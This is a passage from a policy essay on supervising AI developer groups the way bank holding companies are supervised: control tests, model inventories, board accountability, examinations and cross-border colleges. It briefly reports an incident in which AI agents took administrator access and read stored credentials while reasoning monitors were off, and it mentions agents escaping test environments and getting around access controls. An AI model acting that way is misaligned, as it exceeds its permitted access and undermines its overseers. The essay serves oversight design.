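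A law should therefore cover a group that meets either test. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers of this kind, including one for any developer that has trained a model using 10^26 operations or $100 million worth of computing power.

### A European law that already binds whole groups

The European Union has a rule against splitting a business to escape regulation, though its purpose is to protect competition, not safety. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 regulates "gatekeepers", the groups that run search engines, app stores, social networks and other services that businesses need to reach their customers. Its duties apply to an "undertaking", which it defines to include all companies linked by direct or indirect control. Alphabet as a whole is therefore the gatekeeper for Google's search engine.

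The European Commission presumes that a group is a gatekeeper if it meets tests of size, reach and durability. The group must have had either at least €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. In each of the last three years, the service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A group can contest the presumption. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a group that does not meet these thresholds.

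Article 13 forbids a company to divide its services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the thresholds. The Act also has several features that resemble bank supervision. A gatekeeper must tell the Commission before it buys another digital company, even one too small for ordinary merger review. It must have compliance officers who are independent of its operating businesses, and their head must report directly to the board. Fines can reach 10 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover. The conglomerate in the California example, which has $80 billion of revenue, could be fined about $8 billion under the Act, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

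The Act shows that a legislature can hold a technology group responsible as one enterprise without first working out how to measure its risk. It is weaker evidence about safety supervision, because its duties mostly concern how a group treats competitors and customers, its original list of services does not include AI models as such, and it does not station examiners inside companies. The rule against splitting also depends on purpose, which a company can dispute. The parent of A, B and C might say it set up three laboratories because they work on different problems. An AI law could avoid that argument by requiring affiliates' figures to be added together automatically, and keep a rule on evasion for arrangements the control test misses.

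### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI is a good test of the first step because its shareholdings are misleading. When it restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft's share fell to 25 per cent in June 2026 and 24 per cent in September, according to a Microsoft filing reported in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). If the Foundation's share shrank in the same proportion, it is now about 23 per cent. In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). That would buy less than 1 per cent of the company, so it would dilute existing stakes only slightly.

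These percentages measure ownership, and votes are divided differently. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring, gives the Foundation sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. That power comes from a separate class of shares (Class N) and lasts as long as the Foundation holds them. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

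The other shares do carry some votes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, cites the company's certificate of incorporation for a rule that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The statement does not identify the class of shares that Microsoft holds. If every share has one vote and the Foundation still has 26 per cent, the arithmetic is:

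- votes needed to remove a director: 66.7 per cent;
- votes available if the Foundation objects: 100 − 26 = 74 per cent;
- votes available if Microsoft also objects: 74 − 24 = 50 per cent.

Microsoft could therefore help the Foundation protect a director, but it could not choose one, nor could it remove one without the support of most of the other shareholders.

Under the American banking test, the Foundation controls OpenAI Group however small its financial stake becomes, because it elects the whole board. It is less clear whether Microsoft has control, because a right to remove directors may not make its shares voting shares. If they are voting shares, the rule that 25 per cent means control would have covered Microsoft in June but not in September, although the companies' relationship had hardly changed.

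Under the Federal Reserve's rules, Microsoft would probably still be presumed to control OpenAI. The rules presume that an investor with at least 15 per cent of a class of votes controls a bank if their dealings make up at least 2 per cent of the bank's revenue or expenses. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September, which is more than 2 per cent of OpenAI's expenses unless those were at least $500 billion that quarter. Microsoft could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it has no say over who runs OpenAI, and that OpenAI may now buy computing from other companies.

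A supervisor should probably name the Foundation as the parent of OpenAI's group and apply the rules on transferring models to Microsoft as a connected company. Treating all of Microsoft as part of the group would bring in businesses such as Xbox that have no part in OpenAI's safety decisions. But a supervisor could not ignore Microsoft. According to Not For Private Gain, since the restructuring, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Section 23A sets a precedent by allowing the Federal Reserve to treat a company as a bank's affiliate when their relationship could harm the bank.

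Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public raise a different difficulty. The company's seven founders will hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale.

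Under a banking-style test, both the founders' company and the trust would count as controlling Anthropic. Neither runs a business that a safety examiner would want to inspect. A supervisor should be able to vet the people behind them and learn of any agreement between them, but Anthropic's own board is the natural body to hold the group's duties.

### Listing models, computers and agents

An AI group could report on all its companies for the same date, as a banking group does, with a list of models in place of a balance sheet. For each model in the invented group, the list would show:

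- which earlier model it came from, and how much computing each affiliate added;
- which companies hold the weights or can change them;
- which safeguards it has, and which tests the company ran on this version;
- which computers it runs on, who uses it, and for what internal work.

The list would show that B's model began as A's and that B may still be relying on A's tests. To avoid disputes over when a changed model counts as new, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest letting a developer draw the boundaries between its models as it likes, as long as an up-to-date document covers every model.

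AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, need their own entries in the inventory because they can use passwords and change other systems without anyone copying a model. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, agents gained administrator access to internal systems and read hundreds of the company's stored credentials, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on the tests involved. An inventory that recorded the monitoring of each type of agent could have exposed that gap beforehand, if filled in honestly. About 1,200 agents took part in the tests, so the group should list the kinds of work agents do and the systems they can enter, rather than each agent.

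The objection on cost first applies here, because a large technology group may have hundreds of companies that use AI to draft letters or sort invoices, and a complete list of such uses would soon be out of date. A sensible rule would require full entries only from affiliates that hold model weights, retrain powerful models, run the group's training computers or give agents access to sensitive systems. Other affiliates could confirm once a year that they do none of these things. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost, but a developer that does not know who holds its model should probably pay to find out.

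### One board that answers for the group

Banking law makes the holding company's managers responsible for its subsidiaries' risks, and the "inclusion" approach to technology groups would do much the same. For AI, the important power is the power to delay or stop a model. A supervisor should be able to name one board that has this power over every affiliate and hold that board responsible for using it.

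OpenAI already has a version of this arrangement in the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The California Attorney General secured a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve safety decisions. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as an observer.

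The committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and that its requests for information had delayed other models. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation's board was mostly overseeing its own members. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only the Foundation, but had not done so when the campaigners published their update in September.

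The Hugging Face attack showed why staff matter. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. A part-time committee could have full power to stop the tests and still hear about them too late to use it.

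To use its formal authority, a parent board would need prompt information from affiliates and some independence from the developer. A law could list events that an affiliate must report to the board within a day, such as an agent escaping its test environment. It could also require the board to have several members who do not manage the developer, together with staff who do not report to the product teams. One possible duty that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention is appointing a chief risk officer who answers directly to the board.

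Microsoft's internal system has some of these parts. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, about 40 senior researchers and engineers advise on the company's AI principles, and a responsible AI council meets quarterly and reports through the chief executive to a board committee. Under this arrangement, the people who want to launch a product can shape what the directors hear about it.

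The rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore profit on safety matters would be hard to copy at Alphabet or Microsoft, where shareholders never agreed to it. A legislature could reach a similar result by directly prohibiting the parent company from approving a launch until the required tests are complete, with a penalty based on the group's revenue.

### Examining affiliates

The Federal Reserve can examine a holding company's subsidiaries, and the FDIC gets access to Ford's companies through a written agreement. An AI supervisor could likewise have the right to examine every affiliate but routinely use it in only a few. In the invented group, examiners would visit A and B regularly and C less often, and would question the parent about launch decisions. They would examine another subsidiary only if the inventory or a report gave them a reason.

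Once inside, examiners could interview employees at all levels and evaluate a product before it goes on sale, as Wills describes. In a group, they could also compare answers from different companies. If A's engineers say that B never received the full weights, but B's engineers say they keep a copy, the supervisor has found a discrepancy that neither company would have reported.

The objection about trade secrets is strongest here, since a supervisor with notes on several developers' methods would be a tempting target for spies. Examiners can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and computers, and they would almost never need to take away weights or training code, but they would still remember what they learned. Secrecy is also a reason to prefer examination to detailed public rules, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest when they note that a regulation describing which algorithms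 are dangerous might itself give foreign adversaries valuable information.

Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the attorney general can hire outside experts to review certain major transactions, and the OpenAI Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. The same arrangement could pay for technical examiners, whom governments struggle to hire at civil service salaries. Wills thinks agencies can also attract people by offering them real decisions to make in the public interest. That may work for some engineers, but probably not enough.

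Outside experts may make regulatory capture worse, because many will have worked for a developer or hope to. A supervisor could limit the danger by rotating examiners between groups, temporarily barring them from jobs at companies they have examined, and having a second team review decisions to take no action. The banking record gives little reason to expect much from these familiar precautions. Group-wide access also creates a risk that an examiner with a right to enter Google's search company will begin asking about advertising or political content. Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other matters to other regulators. The law should therefore limit the right of entry to inquiries about powerful models and the decisions about them, whichever affiliate holds the records.

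### Passing a model to an affiliate

The rules would have to rely more on conditions and bans, because a cap like the one on a bank's loans to its affiliates would not suit AI models. How strict the rules are could depend on whether the developer keeps the weights.

If affiliate C only needs to use affiliate A's model, it should be able to do so on A's computers without anyone's advance permission. If affiliate B wants its own copy to retrain, A should first need the parent board's consent, and the supervisor should know about the transfer. B would have to protect the weights as well as A does, give examiners access, and test the retrained model again before anyone used it. As with a bank's foreign offices, nobody should send weights to an affiliate in a country whose laws keep examiners out.

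Agents' access should count as a transfer too. If A's agents can log in to B's training computers, a fault in A's model can affect B even though B has no copy of that model.

OpenAI's agreement with California requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models, employees and other resources without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The terms of access to research and technology must protect the value of the intellectual property, but the agreement sets no security standard for the recipient. A bank that provided a free service to an affiliate might also violate Section 23B of the Federal Reserve Act. For AI safety, however, the price hardly matters, because a model is just as dangerous whether a sister company pays the market rate or gets it free.

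### Purchases, sales and restructurings

California's agreement with OpenAI gives the state a mild version of a bank supervisor's approval powers. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice counts only if it contains all the material facts. But the agreement gives the attorney general no express veto.

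OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which may test the arrangement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. A supervisor with approval powers could make their survival a condition of the sale.

For AI groups, approval of an investment or acquisition should depend on who will be able to hold, change or release a powerful model. When OpenAI raises $11 billion from investors who gain no such power, a supervisor has no reason to delay the deal. If a group buys a coding start-up that will use the group's model through the developer's computers, the group might need only to notify the supervisor and set a date by which the start-up will follow its safety rules.

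A sale can be more dangerous than a purchase. Suppose the parent wants to sell C, whose model used 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold. A performed most of those operations, so the buyer would acquire most of the work behind A's model. Before approving the sale, while it still had authority over C, the supervisor could require C to delete the model and continue through A's computers, or require the buyer to accept the same duties. Developers would fear long delays, so the law should treat a deal as approved if the supervisor does not respond in time, as American banking law does after 91 days.

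### Making the parent pay for safety

The "source of strength" duty requires a holding company to be able to support its bank. In an AI group, the developer may need money to retest a model after an affiliate changes it, repair defences after a theft, or guard the weights if the business fails. A parent that profits from a model should pay for this work even if the developer is a separate company with a small budget.

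Under OpenAI's written terms, the operating company supports its parent, supplying the Foundation with people and technology because a charity could not otherwise oversee a business of that size. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion on paper in September 2026. But the Foundation has the same weakness as a bank holding company, because if a serious accident ruined OpenAI Group, the stake would lose much of its value just when the money was needed.

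A supervisor could deal with this by requiring the group to set money aside in advance. If the invented group spends $60 million a year on testing and security, it might have to keep that amount in a separate account, so that the work could continue for another year if its other money ran out. The reserve would equal 5 per cent of the group's $1.2 billion research spending, though both dollar figures are made up. It would pay the testers and guards for a time but, unlike bank capital, would not indicate how much loss the group could absorb.

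Funding for safety work is also easier to require than time. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs say that a chatbot fostered psychological dependency. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, they also allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. A funded safety team that cannot finish its work is little better than an unfunded one, so the duty to fund the team has to be paired with a duty on the parent board to wait for its work to be finished.

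### The whole group or only its AI companies?

Suppose A, B and C belong to a technology conglomerate with 200 subsidiaries. A legislature could apply these seven steps to the whole group or only to a separate AI sub-group inside it. It could also make little use of the steps, and instead set conditions on the transfer of models and leave each company under its own rules.

| | Whole group | AI sub-group | Transfer conditions |
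|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The top parent, for all 200 subsidiaries | A new AI holding company, for A, B and C | Each company that sends or receives a model |
| Who sees the parent's decisions | The supervisor | The supervisor, only if the law adds a special right | Nobody outside the group |
| Main cost | Reporting across unrelated businesses | Moving staff, computers and contracts | Enforcing many separate agreements |
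| Likely way around it | Hiding control through nominees or contracts | Leaving AI work in companies outside the sub-group | Ignoring a breach by the parent |

Transfer conditions would be the easiest to introduce and would also work for contractors, customers and part-owners such as Microsoft, which control tests do not cover well. But they depend on companies enforcing promises against each other. A laboratory is unlikely to sue the parent that appoints its directors, so a public authority would need the power to enforce the conditions itself.

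The sub-group has better precedents. The United States made large foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under a local holding company, and China did something similar with some groups' financial businesses. Examiners would need to understand four companies instead of 200, which would limit the cost and make them less likely to stray into other matters. The weakness, as with "segregation" in finance, is that the top parent still controls the budget and the launch date, and a boundary strict enough to keep it out might remove its reason for owning a laboratory.

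Whether supervision covers the whole group or only an AI sub-group barely matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, because nearly everything they do is AI. The choice matters most for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX. For them, the best starting point is probably a supervised AI sub-group with two additions. The top parent's board would be accountable for any decision it made about the laboratory's models, and examiners could see the records of those decisions. Every company outside the sub-group, whether or not the parent owned it, would have to accept the transfer conditions before it received a model.

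This arrangement would become hard to defend if the inventory showed that most of the group held or retrained its own copies. At Alphabet, for instance, search, phones and cloud computing might all end up inside the sub-group, and the parent would be paying to maintain a boundary that left very little outside it. Supervising the whole group would then be simpler, as the Digital Markets Act already does for competition.

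## Which country would supervise a group that operates in many?

The test that bank supervisors use would make the United States the home authority for all seven groups described earlier, including Alphabet and Anthropic, because their parent companies are based there. But as of early December 2026, no federal agency had the powers that a home authority needs. The European Union does have powers over the same companies, but they mostly concern what the companies offer in Europe, and as a host authority it cannot stop a training run in the United States.

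### Who would be the home authority?

A group's home country is easy to identify when its parent, managers and main operations are all there, as they are for most American developers. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because its headquarters are in London and Alphabet's are in California. European law after BCCI placed a bank's supervisor near the people who ran the bank. In an AI group, the people who matter most are those who can approve a launch or fund a training run. At Alphabet they include the parent's board, so an American authority would have the stronger claim to lead. A British authority would be a host supervisor with an unusually important laboratory to examine.

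A home authority must also be able to supervise the whole group, and state AI laws provide little of what the 1992 minimum standards expected. California receives summaries of some risk assessments, and New York will be able to add reporting requirements, but neither can examine a parent company or reject a group structure because it cannot be supervised. A foreign official would therefore have no home supervisor to contact about OpenAI's worldwide operations.

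### The American position since October 2026

On 4 October 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The force coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the agency that manages the federal civil service.

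Clayton said the force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Those powers do not include licensing frontier developers or examining them as a bank supervisor would.

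The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors can punish a developer for breaking the law, but they do not normally visit a company to check whether its safety tests are adequate.

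Congress could create a proper home authority. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

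That power would make the Commerce Department the most plausible American home authority, because it covers what a developer does with a model before release. But the standard for using it is high. BCCI's supervisors needed to act when the group's structure was impossible to understand, long before anyone could have shown that disaster was imminent.

The bill's sponsors no longer agree on what should happen to state laws. Their draft would have overridden some of those laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at a debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline under which more protective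 state laws would survive. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to find for strong rules. Other proposals would give the decisive powers to different bodies. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, while another would pause advanced development until Congress set up a new agency. If Congress passed more than one of these, it would have to name a lead authority. Otherwise, American agencies could pass responsibility to one another, as they did with BCCI.

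Meanwhile the administration has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a team solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the team defeated the frontier laws in court before Congress replaced them, foreign authorities would lose the partial counterparts they have in the states.

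### What the European Union can do as a host

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by investigating, ordering corrections and imposing fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, itself or with independent experts. For an evaluation, it can request access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). If the provider offers commitments to reduce such a risk, the Commission can make them binding.

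A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or denies access to a model (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

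The maximum fine for a laboratory inside a conglomerate depends on whose turnover counts. If the laboratory has revenue of €20 million and its group has €80 billion, the maximum is €15 million based on the laboratory's turnover and €2.4 billion based on the group's. Christoph uses the group's turnover to estimate that Alphabet could face a fine of more than €9 billion. But Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, whereas the Digital Markets Act expressly regulates the whole undertaking, so a parent company could argue that only the laboratory's turnover counts.

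A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, even if it has no office in Europe, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. A summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers the AI Office's questions, and must end the arrangement if the provider breaks the rules. The requirement also covers a developer that sells only a chatbot in the EU, because a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product and offers that product there, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

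So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risks. Mätzler's firm represents such providers in the EU. The European Commission still regards technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough. Bank supervisors work in a similar way, but the AI Office may not have the staff for it. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Federal Reserve had about that many on its teams at eight banking groups in 2014.

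The AI Office should at least learn of important models early, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one. But the Office has no express right to examine the parent company, and withdrawing a model from Europe does not stop the developer from using it in America.

This is a bigger weakness than it would be in banking. A country that keeps out a badly supervised bank makes its residents much less likely to lose deposits when the bank fails, but even if it keeps out a badly supervised AI model, the developer's agents can still break into computers there, and somebody abroad can still use the model to help make a weapon. Refusing access to a model is mainly a way for the host country to put pressure on the developer and its government.

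### An AI version of the 1992 bargain

The AI Act imposes the same basic duties on foreign developers whether or not their home country supervises them. An AI version of the banking bargain would reward good home supervision. No country has adopted one, but it could work as follows:

1. A developer asks to offer a powerful model in the host country or to store the model's weights there.
2. The host asks whether a home authority supervises the developer's whole group, and whether that authority can inspect models in internal use, question the parent and delay a launch.
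3. The two authorities agree on what information the host will receive, and the home authority confirms that it does not object to the release.
4. If the host is satisfied, it relies on the home authority's tests and checks only local matters, such as whether the safeguards work in the local language.
5. If it is not satisfied, it refuses access or supervises the local service itself.

The last step would give developers a reason to want a competent supervisor at home. Suppose ten countries each need 200 days of a developer's staff time to evaluate a new model, or 2,000 days per release. If the home country's evaluation takes 200 days and the other nine countries then need only 20 each for local checks, the total falls to 380. These figures are invented, but developers that complain about duplicated rules would stand to gain from the arrangement.

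When a host country supervises a foreign bank's local business separately, it can make the bank keep capital in a local subsidiary. But making an AI developer keep a copy of its model weights there would create another place from which they could be stolen. The host would do better to require access for testing, records of local use and a representative with the authority to switch the local service off.

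The host would also have to judge the home authority by the supervision it actually carries out. When Europe demanded an equivalent group supervisor, the SEC set up a thinly staffed programme for investment banks, and an American government might offer something similar for AI. A host that wants a public authority with access to the group should not accept, for instance, the voluntary auditors and board committees under the White House Accord as a substitute.

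### Certifying countries instead of companies

The closest published proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues. They propose that governments create an International AI Organization, which would certify countries, not companies or individual AI projects, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. A country might have to adopt both measures to be certified, in which case each new participant would increase the pressure on countries that had not joined.

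The proposal draws on international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Aviation is a particularly close parallel, because the American aviation regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States, even if the airline itself is safe. As in the 1992 standards, companies lose opportunities when their home authority is weak, so they have a reason to press it to improve.

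Unlike the 1992 standards, jurisdictional certification would have a central body judge each country's supervision, a role the Basel Committee declined for itself. A small country would not have to assess American supervision itself, but if a certificate were wrong, every country that relied on it would make the same mistake. The central body would also come under heavy pressure to certify the United States and China.

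The import ban partly addresses the problem of remote services, since customs officers can stop a shipment of cars more easily than a chatbot's answer. But many products may soon involve AI somewhere, if only in a design or an invoice, so officials would need a rule about how much AI would trigger the ban. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which might make it easier for governments to accept, but an accident with a military model could be just as dangerous, and the same laboratory might build both kinds.

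The Basel Committee's most useful idea for AI groups is to divide the supervision of a particular company between its home country and the host countries, but proposals that draw on the main financial bodies have mostly borrowed other things. Mehta takes bank capital requirements as a model for measuring and limiting AI risk. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), suggest a Geotechnology Stability Board with a role like that of the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee.

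### What a supervisory college could share

Whichever authority led would need a way to exchange information with the others. For banks, the home authority usually sets up and chairs a supervisory college for each group with significant business abroad. The members agree on how to protect confidential information, then exchange assessments of the group's main risks, coordinate inspections and plan for a crisis. A very large group may have a core college for its most important host authorities and a wider one for the rest. An authority that receives information should, where possible, consult the authority that supplied it before taking serious action based on it.

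Most supervisory colleges cannot give orders. But for banks, EU law requires the members to try to agree on a group's capital. If they have not agreed within four months, the home authority decides for the group and each host authority decides for the subsidiary it supervises. BCCI's college had no such rule, and its members could leave a meeting without deciding anything.

An AI college could start by sharing information that reveals little about how a model works. Suppose an American laboratory's Irish affiliate retrains the laboratory's model, and its Japanese affiliate uses the original to run customer-service agents. Japanese officials discover that the agents are getting around access controls. The officials could make the affiliate switch the agents off without help from other countries. Through a college, they could also warn the American authority, which would check the original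 model, and the European Commission, which would check the Irish version. They would need to share the model's version number, the kind of failure and whether the repair worked, but not the weights or step-by-step instructions for repeating the failure.

Some governments already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU. According to Christoph, the network is developing common approaches to testing and documentation. These would help the members of a college understand each other's results, although the network does not supervise any developer.

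### Secrecy, rivalry and models without a local office

Governments may refuse to share the most important test results. The home country may classify what it learns from testing whether a model can find unknown software flaws or help make a biological weapon. The home authority may also want the capability for itself. The American force includes senior intelligence and defence officials, and Trump has told it to keep the United States ahead in AI. Officials with that task might keep quiet about a dangerous model because it was useful, or because a warning would hurt an American company. Bank supervisors sometimes protect national champions too, but their reports seldom contain military secrets.

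A host could adopt the simple check that supervisors recommended in 1990 and ask the home authority only whether it objects to a release. The home authority could answer without giving its reasons. The host would have to test some of the models itself to find out whether the answers were reliable.

Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to work around. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on governing AI, according to Cybernews. In November members of both American parties sought tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that one proposal would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Jurisdictional certification would also restrict chips, but a country could regain access by improving its supervision, an incentive that a permanent ban would not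 give China. American officials would probably not trust a Chinese authority's word about a Chinese developer.

Home and host authorities are therefore more likely to reach agreements when their countries are allies. The United States and China could still warn each other about escaped agents or stolen models, since neither would have to certify the other's supervisors to do that.

Even a host country willing to refuse a model may struggle to keep it out if the developer has no local office or assets. It could fine the developer but might not be able to collect. It would have to act through app stores, payment companies, cloud providers and local businesses that use the model. This could work against a subscription service, especially one that depends on large corporate customers, but would do little against a model whose weights anyone can download. The EU requires even the provider of an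 open model to appoint a representative if the model poses systemic risks, and the Commission can request a recall, but neither will retrieve copies from private computers.

A host can also become too dependent on a model to refuse it. If hospitals and banks rely on a foreign developer's service, withdrawing it would cause immediate harm to prevent an accident that might never happen. The Bank of England faced a similar choice over BCCI in 1990 and let it stay open. Hosts would be more likely to get the access they need if they negotiated it before a model came into wide use.
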